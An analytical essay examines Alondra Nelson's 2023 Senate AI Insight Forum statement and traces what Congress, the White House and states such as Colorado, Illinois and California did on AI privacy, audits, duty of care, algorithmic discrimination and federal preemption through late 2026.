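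Guests also meant different things by safety. Tegmark wanted the forum to discuss AI that escapes human control, while Cohere called the fear of such risks a distraction that was convenient for the largest companies. Both could agree with Nelson's sentence about safe and effective systems.

The senators who ran the forums were closer to Nelson's optimism. Todd Young told an interviewer in November 2023 that he had expected more disagreement about the role of government and was "frankly a little surprised". In the floor speech that Senate Democrats published the day after the second forum, Schumer said the main point of consensus was that government needed to be involved. That is much less than agreement on seven principles, because it is compatible with a privacy law but also with a program that only funds research.

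### Principles and policy levers

"We may disagree on a specific policy lever," Nelson wrote, but she was encouraged by "our unity on the underlying principles". The principles describe what people should be able to expect from AI, and a policy lever is a means of achieving it, such as a ban, a compulsory audit, a new agency or a research grant.

Forum participants proposed several ways to put the safety principle into practice. Givens wanted Congress to require companies to assess their systems before and after release, under rules strict enough that they couldn't certify themselves against vague standards. Venkatasubramanian wanted companies to show their work to an independent authority. Cohere wanted government to support standard tests, but thought the field was too immature for regulators to evaluate models formally. Rounds wanted a "good referee" modeled on ASTM, an organization that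 publishes voluntary technical standards. A company with an unsafe product would have to answer to an outside body under Venkatasubramanian's plan, but under a voluntary standard it could ignore the problem unless another law applied.

Case and Doerr both wanted startups to flourish but favored opposite approaches to regulation. Case said a rule forcing telephone companies to open their networks had made companies like his own America Online possible. Doerr wanted regulators to leave acquisitions alone because far more startups are sold than go public.

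The public agrees on more than Nelson claimed, since majorities also support specific policies. In a survey by the AI Policy Institute, a Washington organization, 68 percent of respondents supported a formal government review of the most advanced models before wide release, including 64 percent of Republicans and 76 percent of Democrats, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI*. A Harris survey for a Harvard research center found that 74 percent of voters wanted a bipartisan agency to regulate AI, according to MediaPost's *Poll* (2026).

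Respondents can say yes to each of these without choosing between them. *AI W38 Topline* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports that in the summer of 2026, 68 percent said government had done "too little" to regulate AI, rather than "too much" or about the right amount. That included majorities of Democrats (80 percent), independents (61 percent) and Republicans (58 percent). The center's *AI Topline* (2026), from earlier that year, shows less agreement on whether Washington or the states should take the lead. The federal government was the choice of 52 percent and the states of 15 percent, while a third weren't sure.

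### What a right to opt out would require

The White House's *Human Alternatives, Consideration, and Fallback* sets out what OSTP expected under the opt-out principle. It gives the example of an unemployment benefits system in Colorado that required applicants to verify their identity with a smartphone. No human alternative was readily available, and many people could not get their benefits.

OSTP doesn't name who must provide the alternative, but in its examples the organization running the process does. In Colorado that would presumably be the benefits agency, not the supplier of the identity software. Whether an alternative is "appropriate" depends on what people can reasonably expect in the context and on how much harm the system could do. An alternative is clearly appropriate for unemployment benefits, since OSTP counts government benefits as critical and most programs still have paper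 or telephone procedures. Instead of the smartphone check, applicants could use a process run by people, perhaps a clerk who looks at documents. They would need clear instructions for requesting it, it could not take unreasonably long, and choosing it could not count against them.

Another benefits system shows why "where appropriate" matters. Fraud-detection software for unemployment insurance wrongly flagged people whose files had slight discrepancies, and they lost wages and tax refunds without a chance to explain. They needed someone to review their cases. A right to opt out would make little sense here, because people committing fraud would be the most likely to use it.

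A hospital patient had a similar problem when software confused her medication history with her dog's. She tracked down the error, but her doctors were afraid to override the system, and she went without pain relief. Opting out of the system to deal with a person would not have helped much, because doctors were already treating her. To address this, OSTP said a reviewer's decision must take effect throughout the system and undo the consequences of the old one. For sentencing, medical care and other high-risk decisions, it wanted a person to consider the case before the system could act, even if no one had opted out.

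### Whether agreement this general settles anything

Nelson says "specific examples" show how to put each principle into practice, and the Blueprint contains many. They help answer the objection that people can agree on principles this general only because each person imagines a different law. As examples of human alternatives, OSTP cites laws in at least 24 states that let voters correct a ballot after signature-matching software wrongly flags it. It also cites customer service lines that transfer callers from a chatbot to an employee, and trained "navigators" who help people sign up for health insurance. The Blueprint also asks organizations to publish their average and longest waiting times for human review, which Congress could easily require by law.

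This answers the objection that the principles are too vague to apply, but it doesn't show that people who accept a principle would accept the rule that follows from it. A company that likes the idea of letting people opt out may still refuse to pay for the staff that human review requires. The three practices all involve human help or correction, but none lets people refuse the automated system, so they fit the Blueprint's wording better than Nelson's.

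Agreement on principles is still useful because it rules out some practices. An employer who accepts that people should know when AI is being used can't defend hiding AI screening software from job applicants.

Nelson's reply is weakest for the two points she added, because the Blueprint set both subjects aside and offers no worked examples for them. At the ninth forum, on national security, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, objected to the exemptions from AI safeguards for defense and intelligence agencies. Technology companies there mostly wanted the Pentagon to become a better customer, yet both sides could say they wanted AI to work for national security.

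## What Nelson asked Congress to pass, and what followed

By early December 2026, Congress had passed no general law on any of Nelson's five requests. Several states had acted on them, and much of the argument in Washington had shifted to whether Congress should let the states continue.

### Biden's order and the Senate roadmap

President Biden acted before Congress did, signing an executive order on October 30, 2023, six days after the forum. The order required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government, and told agencies to use their existing powers against discrimination, fraud and threats to privacy. But an executive order can't give agencies powers that Congress hasn't given them, and a later president can revoke it. Donald Trump revoked this one on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, which supports Nelson's decision to ask for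 laws.

The four senators who hosted the forums, known as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, published their conclusions in May 2024 in *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*. They endorsed the $32 billion a year for research and supported a federal privacy law. On most other rules, they asked Senate committees to look for gaps in existing law. On bias, they acknowledged that "some have concerns" and encouraged committees to explore how AI affects different groups.

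Nelson welcomed the attempt at bipartisan agreement but criticized the resulting roadmap. In *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024), she said that a year of closed meetings had produced something "stripped of our shared values", and that the compromises had been made before anyone had written a bill. She thought the senators could have built on the Blueprint and on Biden's order. IBM's chief executive praised the roadmap, while the directors of the AI Now Institute called the forums a "stalling tactic".

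After hearing more than 150 experts, the senators who hosted the forum presented their roadmap as a list of areas of consensus. It was specific about spending but mostly vague about rules, which casts some doubt on Nelson's claim that people already agreed on the principles.

### Terms of use for data

Nelson first asked Congress for a law that "protects and sets terms of use for our data". A company can protect data from thieves, but terms of use would also limit what the company itself does with it, such as selling it or training a model on it.

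The main federal bill in 2026 was the SECURE Data Act, which House Republicans introduced on April 22. According to Mayer Brown's *House Republicans Introduce Secure Data Act* (2026), it would let people see, correct, delete and transfer their data, and opt out of its sale. Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026) reports that they could also refuse profiling that leads to decisions with a legal effect. This is the closest the bill comes to the freedom to opt out of AI, one of Nelson's seven points.

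The bill would let companies collect only the data reasonably necessary for the purposes they disclose. Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, objected that a company could disclose broad purposes in a privacy policy that few people read. If she is right, companies would mostly set their own limits. The bill would also require companies to get consent before processing sensitive data, but even some Republicans doubted that online consent means much. Representative Cliff Bentz of Oregon said he often scrolls past policies and clicks "yes".

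In September 2026, Quinlan (2026) reported in *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* that experts thought a federal privacy law was very unlikely to pass that year. Any bill that has not passed lapses when this Congress ends in early January. A narrower bill on children's online privacy and safety passed the House in June, but key senators opposed it, according to Law360's *House Sends Kids Online Safety Bill To Skeptical Senate*. Meanwhile, 22 states have their own privacy laws.

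### Risk assessments and audits

Nelson asked Congress to support accountability and transparency by "authorizing or funding" tools for risk assessments and audits. In a risk assessment, a company looks for ways its system could cause harm. In an audit, somebody checks the system or the company's claims about it, and the check is more useful if that person is independent. She did not ask Congress to require companies to use these tools, so a larger budget for the National Institute of Standards and Technology would partly meet her request. The Senate roadmap recommended that increase, along with money for the agency's new AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration later kept the AI Safety Institute but renamed it.

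Later proposals for compulsory audits concerned a few companies. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Large developers would also have to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The draft would probably not cover a small firm that sells tenant-screening software, although such software could do the kind of harm Nelson describes.

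Illinois has gone further than Congress. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act requires independent audits every year, according to 葉 (2026) in *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*. Connecticut requires a simpler kind of transparency. Since October 1, 2026, employers there have had to state in layoff notices whether AI played a part, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports.

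### Consumer protection and a duty of care

A duty of care leaves a company to choose its own precautions, and a court or regulator decides afterwards whether it did enough about harms it could foresee. Suppose parents complain to a chatbot company that its product has given children dangerous advice. From then on the company can foresee the harm, and if it changes nothing, it will have trouble defending itself.

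Such a duty would spare Congress from having to predict what AI will do. But companies can't be sure in advance what counts as reasonable, so at first a duty of care might add to the confusion Nelson wanted Congress to end. Agencies could reduce this uncertainty by publishing examples of adequate precautions.

In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that included a duty of care for AI companies, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Colorado had already enacted a version of this duty in its AI Act of 2024, which required companies that developed or used high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. That law never took effect. The legislature postponed it, Elon Musk's xAI sued over it in April 2026, and the state repealed and replaced it on May 14, as LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI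 Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) recounts.

### Algorithmic discrimination

Nelson asked Congress to prohibit unjust "practices and outcomes". The word "outcomes" is the contentious part. Suppose hiring software marks down applicants with gaps in their work history and so rejects more women than men, though nobody intended to treat women worse. A law against deliberate discrimination might not apply, but under a law that also covers disparate impact, the employer would have to show that the rule served a real business need. Opponents think such laws push companies to distort accurate results. Trump's December 2025 executive order on state AI laws suggested that Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to produce false results.

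The main federal proposal is the AI Civil Rights Act. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in 2024 and again in December 2025, but Congress has not passed it. It would ban discrimination by algorithms, including disparate impact, in decisions such as hiring and housing, and would require independent checks before and after a company deploys a system. A model bill from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law comes even closer to Nelson's list. The committee's president, Damon Hewitt, told Miller and Hendrix that the bill combines a discrimination ban with a duty of care, testing, explanations and data protection.

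Illinois's law against discriminatory uses of AI in employment took effect on January 1, 2026, according to AI Law Tracker. Colorado's replacement law, SB 26-189, starts on January 1, 2027 and relies more on helping people challenge decisions. Under it, a bank that uses software to help decide on loans must tell applicants so. If the bank turns an applicant down, it has 30 days to explain the decision in plain language, including the software's role. The applicant can correct factual errors and ask for a meaningful human review. Nelson had left both the explanation and the human reviewer off her list of agreed principles.

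Such rights help with individual mistakes, but they are a weak defense against discrimination. An applicant sees only her own case and can't tell whether the bank rejects people like her more often than others. To challenge discrimination, she needs the state's existing antidiscrimination law, under which developers and users of the software now share liability according to fault. SB 26-189 itself gives individuals no right to sue. The attorney general enforces it, and until 2030 companies generally have 60 days to fix a violation.

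Businesses still found the new law hard to plan for. The attorney general promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw (2026) replied in a US Chamber of Commerce letter, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, that the promise wasn't binding and that the final rules would appear only shortly before companies had to obey them. He asked for at least twelve months. Mills reports that enforcement was on hold because of the xAI suit, though the state kept preparing its rules for January.

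### Room for new companies

Nelson's fifth request was the least specific. She wanted "a more even playing field" so that the same large companies would not dominate AI, but she did not say how Congress should create one. Congress could break up or restrain the largest firms, make them open their services to competitors, or give smaller companies access to computing power.

The Senate roadmap favored the last approach. It supported the CREATE AI Act, which would permanently establish in law the National AI Research Resource, the computing pool for academics. The National Science Foundation has run a pilot of the resource since January 2024. The bill failed to pass in that Congress, and Obernolte reintroduced it in the House in 2025.

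A researcher with access to powerful computers could start a company, but the program would not stop a large firm from buying it or undercutting its prices. Courtney Radsch of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, criticized the senators for not mentioning market concentration. The AI Now directors worried that public research money would flow back to the companies that own the computing infrastructure. The roadmap's other ideas for small firms were modest, such as letting them spend government-backed loans on cloud computing.

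### One national rule

While Congress failed to agree on its own AI rules, Republicans tried to limit state AI laws. In 2025 the House added a ten-year moratorium on enforcing those laws to a budget bill, but on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December, Trump issued an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some broadband funding from states that kept them. Because a president can't cancel state laws alone, he also called for federal legislation to preempt, or override, them.

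The case for a single national rule is a serious one. Gus Bilirakis, the Florida Republican who chaired the hearing on the SECURE Data Act, argued that different state laws confuse businesses and leave people in other states unprotected. Colorado and California show what he means. Both have rules on automated decisions that start on January 1, 2027, and Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, sets out how they differ:

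| | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Organizations of any size, including nonprofits | Businesses above a threshold, such as about $28 million in annual revenue |
| Which software | Software whose output has more than a trivial effect on the decision | Software that decides without real human involvement |
| Which decisions | Lending, housing, education, jobs and health care, plus insurance and essential government services | Lending, housing, education, jobs and health care |
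| Notice beforehand | A short notice that the organization uses such software | A detailed notice that includes the right to opt out |

If an employer's software ranks job applicants, and a manager who understands the ranking studies the files and makes the choice, Colorado's law would probably apply but California's would not. The revenue threshold is also relevant to Nelson's fifth request, because it spares most new companies the cost of complying.

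Supporters of preemption are using Nelson's argument that businesses need clear national rules. But preempting state laws provides clarity only if Congress supplies a federal rule to replace them, which the 2025 moratorium didn't. Even a federal standard can leave people worse off if it forbids states to do more. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House committee considering the SECURE Data Act, said the bill would stop Maryland from banning the sale of sensitive data and end Californians' ability to delete their data from all data brokers in one step. Congress could instead set a minimum and let states exceed it, though companies would then still face different laws in different states.

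The 2026 drafts offered more in return. Obernolte and Trahan's draft would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models, so laws about how banks and employers use AI might survive. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times, and a safety group thought it did too little about advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Senate draft would also override state AI laws. Neither draft had become law when Democrats won both chambers in November. Trump will still be able to veto bills, but Bracy (2026), in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*, expects the result to bring more oversight of the industry.

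### Nelson on "deregulation"

Nelson returned to the subject in January 2026 with *The mirage of AI deregulation*, published in *Science* (Nelson, 2026). She accepted that Trump had rescinded Biden's AI policies but argued that calling the result deregulation was misleading. In her view, the administration intervened in technology more than almost any other in a generation.

She listed its methods a week later in Data & Society's panel discussion *One Year Later* (2026). The government bought a stake in the chipmaker Intel, controlled chip exports, decided which foreign researchers could get visas, and chose which research to fund. It also tried to stop states from making their own rules. Nelson's main objection was that officials could make these decisions in private, without public notice or judicial review. An agency writing an ordinary regulation usually has to publish a draft, invite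 comments and defend the result in court.

She is right that a government that owns part of a chipmaker has not left the industry alone. Her claim about courts is too broad, since importers did challenge Trump's tariffs, another of the tools she named. The Biden administration also restricted chip exports, so some of these methods are not unique to Trump. And preemption without a federal standard would leave companies with fewer rules to follow, whatever else the government was doing. Her argument is strongest as a complaint about accountability. She still wanted the government to steer AI toward public benefit, as she had in 2023, but through laws that people could see and contest.

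### What Nelson left out

Nelson made five requests of Congress but named no bill, no agency to enforce the new rules and no sum of money, which made the requests easier to agree with. She also didn't say whether individuals should be able to sue companies, or whether federal law should replace state law. Both questions divided the House committee in 2026, and anyone drafting a bill from her list would soon have faced them.

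Nelson also proposed neither licensing nor compulsory testing of the most powerful models before release. The omission is surprising because the Blueprint had called for testing before deployment. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, by contrast, asked that day for a central regulator, and for independent audits and a license before anyone could deploy a highly capable general-purpose system (*Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum*, 2023). He wanted developers to have to prove that their systems were safe.

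The federal drafts of 2026 combine parts of both lists. Obernolte and Trahan's draft includes audits. The Senate draft includes a duty of care and would let the government block unsafe models, which is close to what Tegmark wanted. Both drafts focus on the companies that build advanced models, while Nelson was at least as concerned with the landlords, lenders and employers who use AI.

### "Now is not the time to pause"

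Just before her requests, Nelson wrote that "now is not the time to pause." She may have meant that Congress should not pause, since she immediately called on it to act now.

But in October 2023 a "pause" in AI usually meant the one proposed in the open letter that Tegmark's institute had published that March. Under that proposal, developers would stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for six months. Tegmark was in the room, so Nelson's audience could easily have heard a rejection of his proposal. She had also just described the United States as the country that builds world-changing AI. She may well have intended both meanings.

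Even if she did, she and Tegmark disagreed less than the sentence suggests. He pointed out that the letter did not seek a halt to AI development in general, and he also thought that regulation could help innovation. He cited the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident, after which, he said, the country authorized no new nuclear plants for over 30 years. They differed mainly over systems that humans could not control. Tegmark wanted the government to refuse permission to develop them until it had adequate safeguards. Nelson's five requests would let a company go on building them as long as it took reasonable care.
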